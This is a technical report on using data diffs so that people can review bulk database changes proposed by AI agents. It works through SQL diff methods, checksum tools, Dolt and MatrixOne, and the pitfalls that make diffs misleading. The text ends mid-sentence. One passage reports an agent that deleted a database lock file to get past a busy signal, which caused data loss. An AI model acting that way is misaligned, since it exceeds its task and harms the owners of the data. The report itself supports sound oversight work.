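# Data diffs for human review of bulk changes proposed by AI agents

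## What a data diff is, and what approving a bulk change means

A data diff compares two states of the same data and lists the rows that were added, removed or modified. Programmers have long used diffs of source code so that a colleague can read a change before it goes in. Data diffs now have a new use, because AI agents prepare changes to business data and a person has to decide whether to approve them. An agent can prepare several thousand changes in the time a person needs to read a few dozen. The rest of this report is about whether the person's approval means anything under those conditions.

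Most business data is stored in tables in relational databases. *Concepts*, in the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows. In a customers table, each row is one customer, and each column holds one kind of fact, such as a country or a credit limit. The primary key is the column, or set of columns, whose value identifies a row. According to Cockroach Labs, which makes another database, no two rows may share a key value, and no key may be empty. Diffs depend on the primary key because a row's other values can change. A customer who moves to another country is still customer 23917, so *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design for version control inside a database, uses the primary key as a row's stable identity from one version to the next. Without a key, a program can tell that one row vanished and a similar one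 appeared, but it can't be sure that both are the same customer.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, runs it through a software tool, and uses the result to choose the next one. An agent with write access has tools that change data. Willison (2026) describes such an agent for Datasette, his software for exploring databases. The agent shows Yes and No buttons before it runs its tool for writing to the database, though a start-up option named "unsafe" approves everything automatically. The tool runs SQL, the standard language for database commands. A single SQL statement can change one row or every row in a table, so one click on Yes can approve a change of either size.

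The before state is the current data, and the after state is the data as it would be with the proposed change. For a reviewer to compare the two, the after state has to exist somewhere without affecting the live data. It can be on a branch (a separate writable version of the database), in a copy of the table, or in an uncommitted transaction (a set of changes that stay provisional until a final command makes them permanent). The changed set is all the rows that the change adds, removes or modifies. A row-level diff lists each of these rows with its old and new values, while a summary diff describes them with counts, distributions or rules.

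### The customers example

This report uses one invented example throughout. A company has a customers table of 120,000 rows. Most rows have a two-letter country code, but several thousand have a name such as "Germany" instead. The company tells an agent to convert the country column to two-letter codes. The agent proposes modifying 8,000 rows and deleting 40.

| What the agent did | Rows | Result | In the diff? |
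| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Converted the country correctly | 7,600 | right | yes |
| Turned the US state Georgia into GE, the code for the country Georgia | 340 | wrong | yes |
| Converted the country correctly but wiped the credit limit | 60 | wrong | yes |
| Deleted a customer, which nobody had requested | 40 | wrong | yes |
| Left a country name unconverted | 500 | omission | no |

Four lines of the row-level diff might look like this, with the city column, which the agent did not touch, added for context:

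| customer_id | Change | country | credit_limit | city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10482 | modified | Germany → DE | 5,000 → 5,000 | Kassel |
| 23917 | modified | Georgia → GE | 12,000 → 12,000 | Atlanta |
| 51206 | modified | France → FR | 8,000 → empty | Lyon |
| 77034 | deleted | Spain → (gone) | 2,500 → (gone) | Cádiz |

Of the 8,040 changed rows, 440 (about 5.5%) are wrong. Neither figure includes the 500 rows that should have changed but didn't. A diff doesn't contain unchanged rows, so a reviewer could read every line carefully and still not find out about them.

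A summary diff of the same change could be as short as "8,000 modified, 40 deleted, none added; country changed in 8,000 rows, credit_limit in 60". A reviewer who remembers that the task concerned countries has reason to question the deletions and the credit limit changes. The summary doesn't show the Georgia error, because those 340 rows are counted among the 8,000. The row-level diff does show it, but among 8,040 lines, which would take about 11 hours to review at 5 seconds a line. Even 5 seconds is fast for a reviewer who has to check the city to work out which Georgia is meant.

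Computing a data diff is easier than reviewing it, at least in a database built to produce diffs. Gou and colleagues updated a million random rows in a large test table with a primary key, and their system produced the diff in 3.27 seconds. At 5 seconds a row, a person would need almost 1,400 hours to read it.

### From code review to data

Version control for source code goes back to the 1970s, and Git is now the standard tool. A programmer makes changes on a branch, and a colleague reads the diff, which usually shows deleted lines in red and new ones in green, before the branch is merged into the main code. Databases could keep old versions of data for recovery, and services such as Snowflake and Neon can create a writable clone very quickly. But Gou and colleagues point out that none of these can list the rows on which two clones differ, or merge one clone into the other. Most of that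 team work for MatrixOrigin, whose database does both, so they have an interest in pointing this out. A few newer systems apply Git's operations to tables. *GitLake* (Wang, Barros and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for large analytical data stores, with agents working on isolated branches while humans review and publish the results.

The slogan "agents need diffs" comes, somewhat indirectly, from an October 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was discussing why language models had done so much better at coding than at other office work. He said that code is text, and that software for displaying changes to code already exists, so an agent can use it. Slides, he said, have no such software. "How do you see the diff?" he asked, adding that someone would have to build it.

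Karpathy did not mention databases or say that agents need diffs. The phrase comes from DoltHub's *Andrej Karpathy Says Agents Need Diffs*. DoltHub sells Dolt, an SQL database with Git-style version control, and its article extends his remark into a much wider argument. It argues that agents will not get everything right the first time, so humans must review what they propose, and that review at scale requires branches and merges as well as diffs. The company was already making this case seven months earlier, when DoltHub (2025) compared an agent's mistakes to those of support staff, whose refunds a manager has to approve.

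DoltHub's *Agentic Systems Need Version Control* makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It claims that coding agents are ahead of other agents because programmers can see a wrong change in the diff and revert it, and that agents working on other kinds of data can catch up if that data gets the same protection. DoltHub sells the product it says is missing. The argument could still be true, but an exchange on the podcast counts against it. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, told Karpathy that he had struggled to get much value out of models even on pure language tasks, such as rewriting transcripts, and Karpathy said that he had no very good answer. A transcript is text, so any text-comparison program can show what a model changed. Evidently, having a diff available is not enough to make an agent good at a job.

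A more modest claim holds up better: without a diff, a person has no practical way to check what an agent did. DoltHub's *Cursor for SQL* (2026) demonstrates this by giving an agent the same request twice. On an ordinary MySQL database the agent inserted its rows and reported success, the screen looked exactly as before, and the user could inspect the result only by writing queries for the new data. On Dolt the altered tables lit up in yellow, a checkbox filtered the view to changed rows, and the agent waited for confirmation before it committed anything. (MySQL could have held the inserts back in a transaction too, though somebody would still have had to write the comparison.)

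DoltHub goes too far in concluding that the confirmation step makes it "impossible for the agent to break your database". DoltHub's *How Do You Build Products for Agents?* (2026), published six months later, describes an agent that kept getting a busy signal from Dolt, traced it to an internal lock file, and added code to delete that file periodically. The application lost data. Reviewers could not have foreseen this from a diff of the tables, because the lock file is not in a table.

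The demonstrations are also tiny. In DoltHub's sample application, a user asks for pancake ingredients and gets a diff of seven rows. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy praised red-and-green diffs because they let a human audit a fallible system quickly, but he said that very large ones were of no use to him because he is still the bottleneck even when the code arrives instantly. His remedy is to work in small steps, which helps when each step depends on the last and an early mistake would spoil the rest. It does little for the customers table, where splitting the change into eighty batches of about a hundred rows would still leave the reviewer with 11 hours of reading.

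### When approval is meaningful

DoltHub writes that pressing Approve moves the blame from the agent to the human, and that this transfer of accountability works as quality assurance. That is plausible for seven pancake ingredients, because someone who will have to answer for the result has a reason to check it, and checking takes half a minute. The reviewer of the customers change has the same reason but doesn't have the 11 hours it would take. If that reviewer approves the change anyway, the company will know who is accountable, but 60 customers will still lose their credit limits.

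From here on, this report uses a different test, its own working definition, which no law or standard prescribes. Approval of a bulk change is meaningful if the review would probably have shown the reviewer a serious error, the reviewer would probably have recognised it, and the reviewer could have refused or altered the change.

This standard depends on whether the review would have caught a serious error, even if the change contained none. Someone who accepts a flawless change without looking at it has not meaningfully approved it. A careful reviewer may well have approved a change despite missing one bad row. The standard also requires a decision about which errors are serious, since 60 lost credit limits could easily matter more than 340 wrong country codes.

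*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published work to this yardstick, though it covers human oversight in general. It starts from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derives four conditions for it to work. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do), self-control, and fitting intentions. The yardstick assumes good intentions and divides epistemic access in two, because with large data either half can fail without the other. A reviewer who stops after the first screen of rows may never see a Georgia row. Another may read dozens of them and approve each one, since GE is the code for Georgia the country. The value "Atlanta" reveals the error, but many diffs would omit that column because nothing in it changed. DoltHub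 reports that most of the agent mistakes it sees are of this sort, reasonable in their immediate context but wrong given some larger constraint. A reviewer who judges each row by itself will have trouble catching them.

Sterz and colleagues count the ability to keep paying attention as part of self-control, and give the example of a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Lapses in attention also affect recognition, since a reviewer is unlikely to be as alert on row 6,000 as on row 60.

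Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to give a person causal power, such as a stop button that does not work. An Approve button is a pseudo-option if the agent has already committed its changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also covers whether an intervention is feasible in practice, including the effort it takes and the consequences of the delay. Suppose the reviewer spots the Georgia error but can only accept or reject the whole change. Rejecting it discards 7,600 correct conversions, and with a deadline close the reviewer may well decide to accept the error. The yardstick therefore includes the power to alter a change.

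The same literature also undercuts the idea that approving a change transfers blame to the reviewer. *Don't blame me* (2026), which reports an experiment on people overseeing a drone, notes that moral responsibility usually requires both a causal link to the outcome and a sufficient understanding of the decision. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the drone's crash than those who had one. These results show how people feel, not how many errors they catch. Sterz and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by argument. They hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible, so a reviewer needs largely the same things to be answerable as to be useful. An employer can still blame whoever approved the change, but if that person had no realistic chance of finding the error, blaming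 them improves nothing. It also comes close to what critics of human oversight already suspect, that the human is there to make an imperfect system look legitimate.

The yardstick doesn't require anyone to read all 8,040 rows. Willison (2026) makes a similar point about software, arguing that reading line by line was never the best way to find out whether a change works. Programmers can run tests instead, and some data errors can also be found without reading the rows. A count reveals the 40 deletions. Reading the diff would never reveal the 500 forgotten rows, but a one-line query can find them by searching the after state for country values longer than two letters.

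## How a row-level diff is computed, and how it can mislead

The row-level diff of the customers change has 8,040 lines, and the reviewer has to trust that they are the right ones. A program picked them out of 120,000 rows by matching old rows to new ones and deciding which values count as equal. If either step is wrong, the diff can list rows the agent didn't change or leave out rows it did change.

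### Comparing two tables in one database

Suppose the before state is in a table called customers and the after state is in a copy called customers_new. A join pairs up rows from two tables that have the same value in some column, here customer_id. An ordinary join drops rows that have no partner. A full outer join keeps them and leaves the other side blank, so additions and deletions stay visible. According to data-diff's *Technical explanation*, which documents an open-source program for comparing tables, this is how data-diff compares two tables in the same database. In PostgreSQL a hand-written version might look like this:

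```sql
SELECT *
FROM customers o
FULL OUTER JOIN customers_new n ON o.customer_id = n.customer_id
WHERE o.customer_id IS NULL              -- added
   OR n.customer_id IS NULL              -- removed
   OR o.country <> n.country             -- modified
   OR o.credit_limit <> n.credit_limit;  -- modified
```

In the customers example, the join produces 120,000 pairs. Forty have no new row, so the agent removed those customers. Every pair has an old row, so the agent added no customers. The other 119,960 pairs have both rows, and 8,000 of them differ in at least one column.

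But the query has a bug that is easy to write. SQL marks an empty cell as NULL, and comparing anything with NULL gives "unknown", which a WHERE clause treats as false. In the 60 rows where the agent wiped the credit limit, the last line of the query compares a number with NULL, so it doesn't detect the change. The rows still appear in the diff because their country changed too. However, using the same comparison to count changes in the credit_limit column would give 0 instead of 60, and if the agent had wiped a limit without changing the country, the diff would omit that row.

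The fix is a comparison that treats NULL as an ordinary value, written IS DISTINCT FROM in PostgreSQL and based on the <=> operator in MySQL. Fan (2026), in *Stop Letting Agents Write Directly to Production*, announces a built-in diff command for the seekdb database, and the command uses the MySQL operator. Fan says that mistakes such as forgetting about NULLs make a hand-written comparison take half an hour.

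Gou and colleagues define their diff by a query that doesn't pair rows at all. It stacks both states into one long list, gives each old row a count of −1 and each new row a count of +1, and adds up the counts of rows that agree in every column. Adapted to the customers table, it is:

```sql
WITH stacked AS (
  SELECT -1 AS n, customer_id, country, credit_limit, city FROM customers
  UNION ALL
  SELECT  1 AS n, customer_id, country, credit_limit, city FROM customers_new
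)
SELECT SUM(n), customer_id, country, credit_limit, city
FROM stacked
GROUP BY customer_id, country, credit_limit, city
HAVING SUM(n) <> 0;
```

An unchanged customer contributes −1 and +1, which cancel. For customer 10482, the old row with "Germany" matches no new row and stays at −1, while the new row with "DE" stays at +1. Customer 77034, whom the agent deleted, leaves a single −1. In total, the query stacks 239,960 rows, and 111,960 pairs cancel. That leaves 16,040 lines, two for each modified customer and one for each deleted one. A program can then use the primary key to put each modified customer's old and new rows side by side.

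The signed union avoids the NULL bug, because GROUP BY puts NULLs in the same group. It also works on tables without a key, even when they contain exact duplicates. If the before state has three identical rows and the after state has one, the result is a single line with −2. But the database has to read and group every row of both states, even when the change is small. That hardly matters for 120,000 rows, but it does for tables a thousand times larger.

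### Comparing checksums across databases

The two states may also be in different databases, for instance when the agent worked on a copy in a separate test system. A join would then require moving one of the tables across the network first. The program data-diff and its later version, Reladiff, avoid most of that traffic by comparing checksums, which are numbers computed from data so that different data will almost certainly give different numbers.

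data-diff divides the table into ranges of key values and has each database compute a row count and a checksum for each range. For every row, the database joins the chosen columns into one piece of text and applies MD5, a standard function that turns any text into 32 hexadecimal digits. It reads the last 15 digits as a number and adds up these numbers over the range. Because this is a sum, the order of the rows makes no difference. Only the count and the sum travel over the network. When both sides agree, the program moves on. When they disagree, it splits the range and repeats the procedure, until the range is small enough to download and compare row by row.

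Suppose the customer numbers run from 1 to 120,000 without gaps, the program splits each range into 10, and it downloads any range with fewer than 1,000 rows. If only customer 23917 has changed, the search goes like this:

| Round | Ranges checked | Rows in each | Range that differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 12,000 | 12,001–24,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,200 | 22,801–24,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 120 | 23,881–24,000 |

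After 30 checksums on each side, the program downloads 120 rows, a thousandth of the table, from each database and finds the changed row.

The agent's change is a much worse case. If its 8,040 changed rows are scattered at random, a range of 120 rows contains about eight of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is roughly 0.933 to the power of 120, or 1 in 4,000. So most likely all 1,000 of the smallest ranges differ. The program then computes 1,110 checksums on each side, hashing every row three times, and still has to download both tables in full.

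The number of rows the program downloads depends on where the changes are as well as how many there are. If the same 8,040 customers had consecutive numbers, perhaps because they all came from one import, only 67 or 68 ranges would differ and the program would download about 8,000 rows from each side. The program splits by key value, so a gap of tens of millions in the numbering can also lead to many queries for rows that don't exist, according to data-diff's documentation.

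The documentation describes the method as optimised for few changes, and recommends a higher download limit when there are many. The method suits a replicated table that should be identical to the original, and the published speeds refer to that case. A copy of Reladiff's README on Socket, a site that lists software packages, claims that the program can compare over a billion rows in about five minutes, "given no differences". For a bulk change by an agent, it will often be simpler to copy the table into the same database and run a join.

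### Skipping unchanged data in storage

Some databases store data in a form that lets a diff skip unchanged parts. DoltHub's *Prolly Trees* describes how Dolt does this. Dolt sorts a table's rows by primary key, cuts them into chunks of about 4 kilobytes, and computes a hash of each chunk (a checksum long enough to serve as the chunk's address). It then lists these hashes, each with the highest key in its chunk, and cuts and hashes that list in the same way. It repeats this until only one chunk, the root, is left. The root's hash therefore depends on every value in the table.

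To compare two versions of a table, Dolt first compares their root hashes. If the hashes match, the tables are identical and the comparison ends. If not, Dolt opens both roots, compares the hashes listed inside, and descends only where they differ. DoltHub's *Efficient Diff on Prolly-Trees* describes this as walking through both versions in key order and, wherever they agree, skipping the largest block they share at that point.

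DoltHub's *Prolly Tree Visualizer* has an example table of 240 rows, stored in three chunks under one root. After an update to a single row, the comparison takes four hash checks and skips two chunks, which together hold 128 rows. Dolt only has to search the other 112 rows to find the change.

This only works if the same rows always end up in the same chunks. The B-tree, the structure that most databases use for their indexes, doesn't guarantee that. It splits its blocks at points that depend on the order in which rows were inserted, so two B-trees with the same contents may share no blocks. Dolt chooses chunk boundaries using a hash of the keys and the current size of the chunk, so the boundaries depend only on the data.

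DoltHub concludes that the time a diff takes grows with the size of the difference, not the size of the table. But Dolt skips unchanged chunks rather than individual rows. If a chunk holds about a hundred customers, the agent's 8,040 scattered changes will touch nearly all of the roughly 1,200 chunks, and Dolt will have to read almost the whole table, though this table is small enough that nobody would notice the extra time.

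Gou and colleagues dispute DoltHub's conclusion. They claim that each branch operation in Dolt slows down as the table grows, because Dolt reads and compares the table's contents. Both sides sell a database, but *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University benchmark for databases with branches, supports DoltHub on this point. It describes the tree as an efficient design for computing diffs, but Dolt's ordinary reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower in its tests as branches and changes accumulated. In its *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026), DoltHub concedes that Dolt underperformed on two of the benchmark's queries, one of which reads a range of 100 rows. Gou and colleagues' database ran four of the benchmark's workflows 8 to 18 times faster than Dolt, but those times include branching and queries as well as comparison, so they don't show which database computes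 a diff faster.

Git4Data, the design by Gou and colleagues, gets a similar saving from a different kind of storage. It runs on MatrixOne, a database that never overwrites its data files. An insertion adds a new file or part of one, a deletion adds a mark identifying the deleted row, and an update does both. A version of a table is little more than a list of files. To compare a branch with the original table, MatrixOne reads only the data written on either side since the base version, the state from which both started. It combines repeated changes to the same key into one, cancels identical changes made on both sides, and looks up the old values of deleted rows in the base version.

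The team tested this on a 100 GB table by updating random rows in a clone and computing the diff, once with the built-in command and once with the signed-union query:

| Rows updated | Built-in, with key | Built-in, no key | SQL query, with key | SQL query, no key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.19 s | 0.85 s | 316 s | 378 s |
| 10,000 | 0.38 s | 22.50 s | 418 s | 397 s |
| 100,000 | 1.73 s | 9.04 s | 429 s | 394 s |
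| 1,000,000 | 3.27 s | 60.19 s | 432 s | 372 s |

With a primary key, the built-in diff was more than 1,600 times faster for the smallest change and about 130 times faster for the largest. Without a key, it was only six times faster at a million rows. The times without a key were also erratic, with 10,000 rows taking longer than 100,000. Gou and colleagues attribute this to extra lookups for deleted rows, whose number varies from case to case.

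The database's makers got these figures by running both methods on their own database, and they didn't time an outer join. The general size of the gap is still believable, since the SQL query has to read the whole table twice and the built-in command doesn't. A reviewer with hours of reading ahead can wait seven minutes for the diff, so the speed matters more to an agent that creates hundreds of branches and compares them all.

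### Rows that match wrongly, or not at all

According to DoltHub, Dolt shows an update as a deletion and an insertion when it can't use the primary key to match the old and new rows. This happens when the update changes a key value or the table has no primary key. In DoltHub's example, changing the first value of the row (1, 1, 1) to 0 produces one line that removes (1, 1, 1) and another that adds (0, 1, 1).

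If the customers table had no key, the summary of the agent's change would read "8,040 removed, 8,000 added" instead of "8,000 modified, 40 removed". The reviewer could still work out that the table had shrunk by 40 rows. But the 40 real deletions would be scattered among 8,000 apparent ones, with nothing to mark them. Large and nearly equal numbers of deletions and additions are the usual sign of this problem. (The format alone is not a sign. In the sample output of data-diff's *data diff*, one ordinary update appears as a minus line and a plus line, but both have the same key.)

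An agent can also break the matching between old and new rows. Suppose it exports the customers, cleans the file and loads it into an empty table, and the database assigns new customer numbers. If the new numbers continue after the old ones, the diff lists 120,000 deletions and 119,960 additions. If they start again at 1, the diff is more confusing, because from the first deleted customer onwards each number belongs to a different customer. The diff then shows tens of thousands of customers whose country, city and credit limit all seem to have changed. A reviewer who sees this should refuse the change even if every address is correct, because orders and invoices elsewhere still refer to the old numbers.

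Duplicate keys make unchanged rows look modified. If the reviewer joins the two states on email address and two customers share one, the join pairs each of the two old rows with each of the two new rows. Two of the four pairs combine different customers, so they look like modifications. Three customers with one address give nine pairs, six of them false. A join with more pairs than either table has rows is a sign of this problem, and a quick count of distinct key values beforehand prevents it. Reladiff's *User guide* lists an option that skips this check because it is resource-intensive on some databases. Skipping it is safe only if the database itself enforces unique keys. An unchanged row with an empty key also shows up as a deletion plus an addition, because NULL doesn't match NULL in an ordinary join.

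### Values that only look different, or only look equal

Percona's *pt-table-checksum inaccurate reports when timezones are different* is a bug report about a program that compares MySQL servers by checksum. A user repeatedly rebuilt the copy of a main server, but the program kept reporting differences even though the data was the same. One server was on US Eastern time and the other on Hawaiian time. MySQL converts stored timestamps to local time when it reads them, so the program computed its checksums from different text. Using the same time zone for both connections fixed the problem. The user couldn't see the cause from checksums alone, but a row-level diff makes false differences of this kind easy to recognise because all the timestamps are off by the same number of hours (five, in this case).

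Databases also store times with different precision. SQL Server's datetime type, for example, can't hold .002 seconds and stores .003 instead. Jumpmind's *Trouble with Timestamps* warns that such losses of precision produce false conflicts, and that rows can collide and merge if the timestamp is part of the key. Reladiff rounds the more precise value before comparing, according to the copy of its README on Socket. This removes the false differences and any real ones too small to survive the rounding, though for times that will rarely matter.

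Ignoring small numeric differences can hide large errors in amounts of money. According to diffly's *Tolerances*, the Python library by default ignores differences of up to about 0.001 per cent between floating-point numbers, which computers store only approximately. That is 0.12 on a value of 12,000 and 100 on a value of ten million. If an agent wrongly added 50 to each of 2,000 balances of ten million, the diff would be empty although the total was off by 100,000. Striim's *Datatype comparison rules* describe a coarser rule for comparing an exact decimal number with a floating-point one. The program uses at most five digits of precision, so it treats 12,345,670 and 12,345,690 as equal.

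Floating-point columns need some tolerance, because otherwise they fill the diff with tiny decimal differences. Datafold's *Best Practices* recommends one for that reason. It makes sense to apply it only to measurements such as weights or temperatures, and to compare money, codes and identifiers exactly. The reviewer also needs to know the tolerance, since "no differences" at 0.001 per cent can still leave out smaller changes.

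For text, the result depends on the database's sorting and comparison rules. By default, current versions of MySQL ignore case and accents when comparing text. If the agent had changed "Cádiz" to "Cadiz" in the city column, both the join and the signed union would count that row as unchanged. PostgreSQL would normally report the change, and so would a checksum over the characters. An agent correcting capitalization could therefore change thousands of rows on MySQL and produce an empty diff. Oracle stores empty strings as NULL, so a table copied into Oracle from another database can seem to differ from the original wherever the original has an empty string.

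Some columns change whenever anything writes to the row, such as updated_at, which records the time of the last write. If the agent ran its country conversion over the whole table, including rows that already had a correct code, all 119,960 remaining rows could get a new timestamp and appear in the diff as modified. This is easy to spot by counting changes per column, because updated_at differs in every row and country in only 8,000. Leaving updated_at out of the comparison restores the correct number of modified rows.

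Leaving out more than that is dangerous. The example in data-diff and Reladiff's *Technical explanation* computes checksums over only the key and updated_at, because comparing fewer columns is faster. According to both manuals, users can compare updated_at alone if they trust it enough. In many systems, however, the application fills in this column. An agent that writes directly to the database bypasses the application, so the comparison misses its changes. Comparing only the column that the task was about is not enough either. A diff limited to the country column would show all 8,000 conversions and all 40 deletions, but none of the 60 lost credit limits.

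The agent may also change a table's columns. Fan requires both tables to have identical column definitions, and Gou and colleagues leave changed definitions to future work. Dolt can compare tables whose columns differ. In an example from DoltHub's *Functions*, an inventory table on one branch no longer has its quantity column and has two new columns, so the diff marks all three existing products as modified. This is accurate, but on a large table it would make any changes to individual values hard to find.

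### Whose changes the diff contains

People keep using the live data while an agent works. Suppose the agent creates its branch at nine o'clock and finishes at eleven. Meanwhile, staff register 25 new customers and raise the credit limits of 150 others, none of them among the agent's 8,040. If the reviewer compares the live table with the branch, the diff contains 65 deletions instead of the agent's 40, because the 25 new customers are missing from the branch. It also contains 150 reductions in credit limits that the agent didn't make, because the branch still has the old limits.

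Gou and colleagues build this reversal into their method. When MatrixOne compares two versions that have both changed since they split, it flips the sign of one side's changes, so a row added to the live table appears as missing from the branch. The diff correctly shows how the two states differ, but it misleads a reviewer who reads it as a record of what the agent did.

A diff of two versions of a table can't distinguish a row deleted from one version from a row added to the other. In Fan's example, a table of three students exists in a current version and an incoming version, and someone deletes Bob from the incoming one. The diff lists Bob as a row that exists only in the current table. The output would be the same if a colleague had instead added Bob to the current table after the split. To tell which happened, a program also has to check whether the base version, from before the split,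 contained Bob's row, which would mean that someone deleted it.

According to DoltHub, two dots between the names of two branches in Dolt compare the branches as they now stand, while three dots compare the second branch with the last state the two had in common. DoltHub uses the three-dot version to show pull requests, in which somebody proposes a branch for merging. For the customers table, it would show the agent's 8,040 changes and none of the staff's. On a database without this feature, the agent's operator can get the same result by keeping an untouched copy from nine o'clock and comparing the branch with that.

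The wrong base can also hide changes. If the staff had corrected 200 of the same country names by hand, the live table and the branch would agree on those rows, and a direct comparison would omit them. The omission is harmless here, but the reviewer would count 7,800 country changes while the agent reported 8,000, and would have to find out why. A diff from the base version doesn't show whether the live data has changed since that version, which matters when the branch is merged.

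Options meant for other situations can also make a diff misleading. data-diff's *How to use* describes a setting that ignores rows from, say, the last five minutes, which is useful when a copy lags behind its original. If the agent modified rows three minutes ago and they have fresh timestamps, the setting removes the new versions from the after state but leaves the old versions in the before state, so the modifications look like deletions.

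When a diff covers several tables, the timing of the copies matters even before the agent starts. Fan points out that if somebody copies the orders, users and payments tables one after another, each copy is from a slightly different moment, so an order may refer to a payment that is missing from the payments copy. A diff between two such sets of copies will include differences that come only from the timing of the copies. A single snapshot of the whole database avoids this.

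### Changes in tables that nobody compared

A diff of the customers table doesn't show changes the database may have automatically made to other tables. Many databases support triggers, small programs that run when a row changes, for example to write a log entry or recalculate a discount. A foreign key, a rule that ties each order to an existing customer, can include a cascade, so that deleting the customer also deletes the orders. If the 40 deleted customers had 300 orders between them, the diff would show 40 deletions, but the company would have lost 340 rows.

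The reviewer therefore needs a list of all the tables that changed before looking at any one of them. DoltHub offers a function that gives this list for any two versions, and another that computes a hash for a single table. If the hash of the orders table is the same before and after, DoltHub guarantees that its data has not changed. A different hash doesn't necessarily mean the data changed, because a change in the storage format can also alter the hash. On other databases, someone can count the rows and compute a checksum for every table before and after the agent's work. That would reveal the missing orders, but not which statement removed them.

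Even a complete comparison can miss such effects if the agent worked on a copy that lacks the original's rules. In PostgreSQL, CREATE TABLE AS copies the rows but none of the triggers or foreign keys. If the agent deletes 40 customers from a table made this way, the diff correctly shows 40 deletions and no change to the orders. The cascade runs only when somebody applies the same deletions to the live table. Copying the whole database reduces this risk but doesn't always remove it. Fan notes that seekdb's command for copying a database keeps the foreign keys within that database but skips those that point to another database. Before approving any deletion, the reviewer should check the live table's foreign keys and triggers.

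## Which diff tools exist and what each shows the reviewer

In the customers example, the agent writes directly to an operational table, one that staff and applications use every day. Many companies copy their operational data into a data warehouse, a database for analysis, where SQL code builds derived tables from the copies. Other agents change these derived tables by editing the code, and the next run rebuilds the rows.

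The reviewer approves rows when an agent writes to an operational table, but approves a rule when the agent edits code. A data diff then shows what the rule does to that day's data. Suppose the agent had put "Georgia becomes GE" into the code behind a derived customers table. The reviewer could find the error by reading the line, correct it and rebuild the table without losing any of the 7,600 good conversions. But a clean diff is weaker evidence that the change is correct than it would be for a direct write, because the code will run again on new data. If the company had no customers in Atlanta yet, the diff would show no wrong rows, and the first error would appear when somebody from Atlanta signed up.

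Dolt suits reviews of direct writes, while audit_helper, SQLMesh's table_diff and dbt's compare-changes feature suit reviews of changed code. A reviewer can use data-diff, its successor Reladiff or Datafold's hosted service for either, because they compare any two tables they can connect to.

### Dolt

Suppose the customers table is in Dolt and the agent has worked on a branch called agent_fix. The command `dolt diff main...agent_fix customers` compares the branch with its base version. For the four customers shown earlier, it would print something like this:

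```
+-----+-------------+---------+--------------+---------+
|     | customer_id | country | credit_limit | city    |
+-----+-------------+---------+--------------+---------+
|  <  | 10482       | Germany | 5000         | Kassel  |
|  >  | 10482       | DE      | 5000         | Kassel  |
|  <  | 23917       | Georgia | 12000        | Atlanta |
|  >  | 23917       | GE      | 12000        | Atlanta |
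|  <  | 51206       | France  | 8000         | Lyon    |
|  >  | 51206       | FR      | NULL         | Lyon    |
|  -  | 77034       | Spain   | 2500         | Cádiz   |
+-----+-------------+---------+--------------+---------+
```

The examples in DoltHub's *Diff* use < and > for the old and new versions of a modified row and a minus sign for a deleted row. The full diff of the customers change would have 16,040 such lines.

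DoltHub's *Command Line Interface Reference* describes several ways to shorten the diff. Adding `--filter=dropped` leaves only the 40 deletions, which a person can read in a few minutes. The `--where` option takes an SQL condition on the old and new values, so `from_country = 'Georgia'` finds all 340 wrong conversions, along with any customers who actually live in the country Georgia. The NULL bug also affects this option because the condition is ordinary SQL, so `from_credit_limit <> to_credit_limit` finds none of the 60 wiped limits. The `--limit 50` option stops after 50 differences. Dolt keeps rows in key order, so these will probably be the 50 affected customers who have been with the company longest, and they may not resemble the rest.

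For totals there is an SQL function, DOLT_DIFF_STAT, which DoltHub's *Dolt SQL Functions* documents along with the others below. For the customers change, its main figures would be:

| rows_unmodified | rows_added | rows_deleted | rows_modified | cells_deleted | cells_modified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111,960 | 0 | 40 | 8,000 | 160 | 8,060 |

(The 160 deleted cells are 40 customers times four columns.) The useful clue is the gap between 8,000 modified rows and 8,060 modified cells. If the agent had changed nothing but the country, the two numbers would be equal, so 60 other cells must have changed as well. These totals don't identify the column. DoltHub's *Dolt System Tables* describes a table called dolt_column_diff that lists the columns changed in each commit, but it doesn't give the number of rows. To get both, the reviewer has to query the row-level diff:

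```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS modified,
       SUM(NOT (from_country <=> to_country)) AS country,
       SUM(NOT (from_credit_limit <=> to_credit_limit)) AS credit_limit,
       SUM(NOT (from_city <=> to_city)) AS city
FROM DOLT_DIFF('main...agent_fix', 'customers')
WHERE diff_type = 'modified';
```

The result is 8,000, 8,000, 60 and 0.

DOLT_DIFF, the function in this query, returns the same diff as the command line, but with each row's old and new values on one line. It requires only permission to read the table, so reviewers can use it from a read-only account. On tables with dozens of columns, the output gets very wide. DoltHub's *Focused Diffs* (2025) announced the `--skinny` option, which narrows the output to the primary key and the columns that changed. But it can hide evidence a reviewer needs. If the agent had modified customers without deleting any, `--skinny` would hide the city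 column, and with it the only sign of the Georgia error. Adding `--include-cols=city` brings the column back.

A query can't join the result of DOLT_DIFF to another table, which is a problem if the customers' addresses are stored separately. For most purposes DoltHub recommends its diff system tables instead, because they have fewer restrictions. One of these, dolt_commit_diff_customers, compares any two versions and gives one line per changed row. The similarly named dolt_diff_customers gives one line for every commit in which a row changed. If the agent had changed "Georgia" to "Georgia, US" in one commit and to "GE" in the next, dolt_diff_customers would have two lines for each of those customers, and a reviewer who counted lines would get too high a total. dolt_commit_diff_customers needs the base version as its starting point, since otherwise it compares the branch with the current live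 data.

DOLT_DIFF_SUMMARY lists the tables that changed, so it is the place to start when deletions may have cascaded. For each table, it reports whether data changed and whether column definitions changed. It doesn't count rows, but DOLT_DIFF_STAT does. According to DoltHub, DOLT_DIFF_STAT returns nothing for a table created or deleted while empty, so it is worth running both.

DOLT_PATCH turns the diff into SQL statements, one for each changed row, such as:

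```sql
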